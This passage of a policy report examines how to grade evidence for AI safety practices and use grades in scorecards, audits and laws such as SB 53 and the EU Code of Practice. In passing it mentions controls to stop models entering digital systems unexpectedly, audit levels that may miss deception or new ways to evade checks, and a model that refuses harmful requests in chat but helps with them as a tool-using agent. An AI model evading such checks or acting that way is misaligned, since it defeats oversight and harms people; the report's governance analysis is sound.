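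| Two grades | Moderate on public evidence, low with confidential evidence | Outsiders can check only the first |

Ignoring secret evidence has the advantage that a company with good results must publish them to get credit, but it gives a company with bad results no incentive to publish.

Trusted readers can learn a lot if they get proper access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), reviewers saw five passages cut from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. But the company may control what they can read and say. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither.

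The terms have since improved for METR. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees broadly the same access as its own risk assessors and let them publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, which METR can describe and dispute in public (CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need permission to publish. A grading panel shouldn't accept that condition, because a company could then release only the favourable readings.

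Two grades are the best option, although they also need trusted readers. The public grade should come first, and regulators should use that one because people can argue with it. The second grade warns regulators when the public one may be wrong. Readers of confidential evidence should also say how much it mattered. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, states in one sentence that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Every grade sheet could include a similar sentence.

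The panel should be more suspicious when secret evidence improves a grade than when it lowers one, because companies rarely hide good news without a reason. The reason may be legitimate, for example if a defence works only while attackers don't understand it. In that case, the company should let the readers run their own test instead of giving them a summary.

### Help from AI

If grading ten recommendations takes half a year, most of the 831 mitigations in the MIT database would still be ungraded for decades, so panels will want to use AI. Medicine is adopting it carefully. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) describes GRADErater, the GRADE Working Group's official tool for rating certainty. Its first version applies explicit decision rules to each reason for changing a rating, and human oversight is one of its seven design principles. The developers are still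 evaluating it and haven't sought formal approval. They plan to add generative AI later.

Wu, Guyatt and Yao (2025) argue in *Efficiency must not compromise trustworthiness in rating certainty and formulating recommendations* (BMJ) that the principles of Core GRADE are an important basis for making this work both efficient and trustworthy. GRADErater won't help AI safety panels much for now, because its rules are for pooled results from many studies, and few AI safety practices have such results.

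The British innovation foundation Nesta learned why explicit rules are useful when it built a tool that summarises evidence for policymakers. Its *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* reports that Nesta first used a language model to rate each document out of five stars. The model didn't handle different types of document well and rated them inconsistently, and users couldn't tell where a score had come from. Nesta then narrowed the model's task to classifying the kind of evidence in each document and explaining the classification. Fixed rules turned that classification into a score, with a penalty for small samples.

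The best model put 76.7% of 90 test documents in the right category, so it got about 21 wrong. Its input was only titles and abstracts, which rarely show whether a study was good. The model would be useful for sorting studies, but a person would still have to read them.

TASTE is a harder test because it requires judgement. In each of its 92 questions, the model has to pick which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would match the preferred answer 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, managed 60%. With only 92 questions, each score could be off by about ten points, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing, which would get 50%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

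These results are only indirect evidence about grading, because predicting which proposal researchers will like is different from checking whether a trial was fair. Models may well be better at checking fairness than at predicting preferences. But rating importance requires the kind of judgement that TASTE measures, and nothing so far suggests that a panel should leave importance ratings to models.

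The wording of the prompt can also change a model's judgments. In *SoundnessBench* (2026), an older open model, Llama 3.3 70B, judged whether research proposals were sound. With a standard prompt, it caught 5.4% of the proposals that experts considered weak and passed all the good ones. With a prompt to be aggressive, it caught 55.6% of the weak ones but passed only 74.4% of the good ones. A panel that could choose its prompt after seeing the results could steer the grades toward the ones it wanted, so the protocol should specify the prompts.

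AI models also have a kind of conflict of interest, since AI developers make them. A panel shouldn't ask Claude to rate Anthropic's classifiers, or Gemini to rate Google's filters. For a first attempt, it could have models from two unrelated companies search for studies, extract the numbers and look for mistakes in the draft sheet. Members should finish their own ratings before they see any from a model, because a model's ratings may influence theirs.

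### Signs of a failing panel

Outsiders can spot many problems from the published sheets alone:

- **Grades never change.** If each weakly supported grade had a 20% chance of changing at review, the chance that none of 20 would change is about 1%.
- **Nothing falls below the middle.** Even in cardiology, nearly half of the recommendations in one audit rested on the lowest level of evidence.
- Nearly every vote is unanimous, or the first ratings are missing.
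- Appeals raise grades but never lower them.
- Strong recommendations become more common while the evidence stays the same.
- Practices that the funders already follow do better than the ones they resist.
- Most of the sheets are past their review date.

Each of these can have an innocent explanation. Funders may follow certain practices because they work, and companies have little reason to appeal against a good grade. The panel can check the more worrying explanation by giving a few old sheets, with the grades removed, to people who have never served on it. If the newcomers consistently give lower grades for the same evidence, the panel should publish that result and regrade the rest.

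## Using grades in company scorecards, standards and law

People who score AI companies or write rules for them could both use a panel's published grades. They now judge companies mostly on what the companies promise and do, and few of their judgements depend on whether the promised practices reduce harm.

### What the scorecards measure

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a way for outsiders to grade a company's safety framework. Graders rate the framework on each of seven criteria, from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"), guided by 21 indicators.

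| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility, robustness |
| Adherence | Feasibility, compliance, empowerment of staff |
| Assurance | Transparency, external scrutiny |

Credibility comes closest to strength of evidence. It means how likely the framework is to keep risks acceptable if the company follows it. Graders look for clear causal pathways, empirical evidence for those pathways, and agreement among experts. Alaga and colleagues treat expert opinion as a weaker indicator than empirical evidence, because experts who agree may share a bias. They prefer evidence that other researchers have reviewed and replicated, but expect that it often won't exist yet. They don't equate credibility with common practice, because the ideal framework might prohibit a company from training frontier models until someone can formally verify that they are safe.

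However, empirical evidence is only one of the 21 indicators, and the rubric has no weights, which Alaga and colleagues list as a limitation. They say a framework with an F for credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would not be praiseworthy, yet averaging its seven grades would put it between a B and a C.

In a footnote, they suggest weighting the scores for the three groups and then multiplying them. Multiplication stops a company from making up for a useless framework with excellent transparency, since a zero for effectiveness makes the total zero. But the weights don't affect the ranking, because they multiply every company's total by the same number. To make effectiveness count for more, a scorer would have to raise that score to a power, for example by squaring it.

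Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored real documents. Their study for the non-profit SaferAI, first published in December 2025 and since revised, rates 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would get 51%. (Anthropic's score is for a policy that it replaced in February 2026. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and the study discloses this.)

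Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a company has made a commitment, not the commitment's quality. A company can earn points for setting a threshold for dangerous capabilities even if the threshold is too high to catch any. It can also earn points for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI, for example, committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. They suggest that raising the median score to 51% could make AI substantially safer, assuming that better frameworks are associated with lower risk. Nobody has tested that assumption, and a panel's evidence grades would at least show which parts of it have support.

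The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than frameworks. In the summer edition, seven reviewers judged nine companies on evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The 37 indicators fall into six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What they mostly measure |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Conduct, such as testing for dangerous capabilities |
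| Current harms | 9 | Some results, such as safety benchmark scores, and some conduct |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Written commitments |
| Existential safety | 4 | Strategy, research and internal monitoring |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Company structure, and whistleblowing policies and record |
| Information sharing | 10 | Disclosure, pledges and public positions |

Only "current harms" depends substantially on results, and the institute calls benchmark performance a floor, not a full picture of harm.

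The reviewers chose their own weights within each domain, and the overall grade is an average of the six domains. Averaging the domains also gives each indicator a weight in the overall grade that nobody chose for its importance. If a reviewer counts the indicators in a domain equally, each indicator on safety frameworks counts for about 4.2% of the overall grade and each one on information sharing for about 1.7%. One of the information sharing indicators is whether the company completed the institute's own survey. The index can't assess how much a company spends on protecting its model weights, because companies rarely disclose it. A company could therefore prevent a lot of harm by securing its model weights and get almost no credit for it.

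The scorecards also give different results. SaferAI's study gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they score only what frameworks commit companies to, whereas other scorecards also consider research and model cards. That is a fair explanation, but someone choosing between the two companies' models would still want to know which of these makes a model safer.

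### How weights can change a ranking

The four practices and invented grades from the start of this report can show what grades could add. Suppose a scorer has rated, from 0 to 10, how fully two companies follow each practice.

| Practice | Importance | Strength of evidence | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securing model weights against theft | High | High | 4 | 9 |
| Outside testing before release | High | Low | 9 | 3 |
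| Watermarking AI-generated images | Low | High | 8 | 5 |
| A channel for outsiders to report flaws | Low | Low | 7 | 5 |

The scorer gives practices of high importance a weight of 10 and those of low importance a weight of 1. To account for evidence, the scorer multiplies each weight by the chance that the practice works, guessing 90% where the evidence is strong and 40% where it is weak. The four weights are then 9, 4, 0.9 and 0.4, which add up to 14.3. Company B's score is (9 × 9 + 3 × 4 + 5 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.4) ÷ 14.3, or 7.0.

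| Weights | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Importance only | 6.6 | 5.9 |
| Importance and evidence | 5.7 | 7.0 |

Company A leads when the scores leave out strength of evidence. It falls behind when they include it, because its best work is on outside testing, which is important but poorly studied in this example.

Company A could object that these weights favor practices that are easy to study. It may have chosen the better practice and scored lower only because nobody has studied it. If such scores mattered to investors, companies would move money from outside testing to practices that researchers can measure quickly. Leape and his co-authors made much the same objection to the ranking of hospital safety practices.

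Leaving evidence out also skews the score, because a company can then earn full marks for an elaborate practice that does nothing. But the objection is right about the 40%, since a low evidence grade doesn't imply any particular chance that a practice works. The two companies would tie if outside testing had about a 69% chance of working, so a scorer who put the chance at 75% would rank Company A first. The scorer should publish the score with and without the evidence weights, along with the point at which the ranking changes. Readers can then see that the order depends on whether outside testing works.

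Evidence weights also give Company A a reason to find out whether outside testing works. If good studies raised the evidence rating for outside testing to "high", Company A's score would rise to 6.6 and Company B's would fall to 5.9. The scorer could add points for any company that lets outsiders run such a study and publishes the result, even if it is bad. Without those points, a company that scores well on a practice nobody has tested might prefer not to have it studied.

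### Where grades could enter rules

A rule can do more damage than a scorecard if the grade behind it is wrong, because companies can't ignore it. The kind of rule should therefore depend on the strength of the recommendation:

| Panel's advice | Reasonable use in a rule |
|---|---|
| Strong, for | A minimum requirement, with an expiry date if the evidence is weak |
| Conditional, for | Adopt the practice or publish a reason for not adopting it |
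| Only in research | No requirement, but funding or credit for trials |
| Strong, against | A ban, or permission only with a published reason |

A conditional recommendation shouldn't become a minimum requirement, because the panel is saying that sensible companies might choose differently.

Grades could be useful in California without any change to the law. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they approach incorporating national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Most of the reporting duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Lawfare. At the moment, a developer can address best practices by simply citing an industry consensus. With grades, it could instead list each strong recommendation, whether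 it follows the advice, and the version of the grade sheet it used.

But the penalties make precise answers risky. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, and that what counts as a violation is still unclear. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise of four weeks of outside testing than a promise of "appropriate" testing. If the state wants precise frameworks, it will need to treat vagueness as a failing too.

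SB 53 could also help produce the evidence a panel needs. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting the law into practice, describes it as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policies, and notes that it has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the state's Department of Technology is supposed to advise lawmakers from 2027 on redefining the law's scope in light of the scientific literature and new standards. That advice could include a list of practices whose grades have changed.

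Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that this kind of law is too hard to update. The group wants federal law to let agencies set binding standards, which could draw on best practices that emerge from companies' own commitments. Letting an agency update the standards makes sense when a grade may last only six months. But an agency that bases its standards on what companies have already promised will end up requiring whatever is popular with them, so it should check the evidence for each practice first.

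The EU has a similar problem with definitions. Its Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines "best practice" as whatever providers of the most advanced models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risks, and "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. Under the chapter, developers will often need to adopt at least the state of the art.

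Neither definition requires evidence that a practice works. A useless filter could count as best practice if every provider believed in it. State-of-the-art methods may be even less certain to work, because the newest methods are usually the least tested. The hypothetical lie detector for AI models described earlier might qualify as state of the art, although the panel recommended using it only in research.

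Grading suits other parts of the chapter much better. Companies must keep a record of why they chose a particular practice, and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. A grade sheet would be a good basis for that record. Companies must also test how well their safety measures work, including against people who try to defeat them, and consider how likely the measures are to become more or less effective. The more a company relies on a measure in judging a risk acceptable, the more thorough the tests must be. The AI Office may therefore come to hold the before-and-after results that companies rarely publish, and a panel should ask for them, at least in summary.

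The chairs who led the drafting suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years, with emergency updates only in very rare cases. That is too slow for a grade that expires in June 2027. The AI Office could instead refer to current grades in its guidance, which the chairs wanted it to provide continuously, without changing the Code's text. It should still decide for itself whether to accept each new grade, because the panel is unelected.

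In Britain, a panel could get involved before the advice is finished. On October 12, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published "Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development", which sets out the practices it thinks developers most urgently need and how it will work with industry to develop them. Judging urgency partly means judging importance. If the institute wrote each practice as a testable claim from the start, it could also record how strong the evidence for that claim was.

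It is well placed to collect some of that evidence because it tests models and their safeguards before release. But this access depends on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In September 2026, the institute said Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. A British grade for a safeguard might therefore not cover the newest model, and the grade sheet should include that limitation.

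The most urgent deadline is in the United States, where six companies signed a one-page White House accord on September 29, 2026, voluntarily agreeing to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump called the approach "self-policing". The companies have since committed to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026.

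Eight weeks isn't long enough to grade anything properly, since even a panel on the fast timetable takes half a year. The companies can still write standards that a panel could grade later, but not if the standards only commit them to "monitor" their models. One aim of the controls is to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. A company could state how many attempts its controls should stop in a drill, run the drill with and without the controls, and keep both results. A panel could then grade the controls later in 2027.

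### Confidence in a company and confidence in a practice

Those external auditors will have to tell people how far to trust their findings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The costs are the paper's own estimates and are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | Cost | What auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
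| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Completely new ways to evade checks |

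At AAL-1, auditors trust most of what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's tests and interview staff to check whether it follows its own policies. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They wrote in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 weren't yet feasible.

An assurance level, which is easy to confuse with an evidence grade, measures how confident auditors are in their conclusions about a company. They could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are very poor. They could also be certain that it follows a practice, even if that practice does no good. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare companies with industry best practices, among other standards, so even a very thorough audit could fail to reveal that a best practice is weak.

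Anyone relying on a safeguard needs confidence both that the company uses it and that it works. Suppose auditors are 95% sure that one company uses a practice with a 40% chance of working, and only 50% sure that a second company uses a practice with a 90% chance of working. The chance of having a working safeguard is similar for the two companies, at 38% for the first and 45% for the second. But the first company should pay for research into whether its practice works, while the second should pay for a deeper audit of whether it uses the practice.

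Audits can also improve the evidence grades. Even at AAL-1, auditors may be able to switch a company's safety classifiers on and off. If they ran the same dangerous requests both ways and published both results, a panel would have a controlled comparison by people who didn't build the classifiers. This would add little to the cost of an audit that already tests the model.

### How people could misuse the grades

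A company that doesn't want to pay for outside testing could cite a panel's low evidence grade for it and make the familiar argument that action should wait until the science is settled. A panel can make this tactic harder by always printing its advice next to the evidence grade, as in "low evidence, recommended conditionally". A regulator can also ask any company that cites a low grade what it is doing about the same risk instead. If the company is doing nothing, the low grade is a poor excuse, because the company has no evidence to support doing nothing either.

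Companies should get even less benefit from a low grade when they could supply the missing evidence themselves. A developer that has never compared its model with and without a safeguard can't reasonably complain that nobody knows whether the safeguard works. The EU's chapter lends some support to this view, since its signatories recognise the role of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor to assess a risk completely.

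High grades can mislead in the opposite way. A company may adopt every practice with a high grade and announce that its models are safe. Suppose those practices address the routes behind 60 of 100 expected deaths a year, and halve the deaths from those routes. They prevent 30 deaths, and the other 70 still happen. A panel should therefore publish a list of the risks that none of its graded practices address.

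No company in SaferAI's study scored above 10% for committing to look for kinds of risk that it hadn't already identified. This is also the most likely gap in a list of well-evidenced practices, because researchers can't test a safeguard against a danger that nobody has thought of.

Practices that work separately can also fail together. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat but helps with them when it runs as an agent using many tools in sequence. They also warn that a company can pass an audit of its best-behaved product while a riskier model it uses internally goes unexamined. A checklist filled in for one product would miss that model too, so companies should state which models each answer covers.

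Once a practice is compulsory, some companies will look for the cheapest version that fits the wording. They might hire inexperienced testers for exactly four weeks and fix only the easy problems. Where researchers can measure the result directly, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model answers, regulators should set a target for it and let companies choose how to meet it. The EU's chapter allows alternative methods if they are more efficient and at least as safe. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so for those regulators will have to require particular practices and inspect how companies carry them out.
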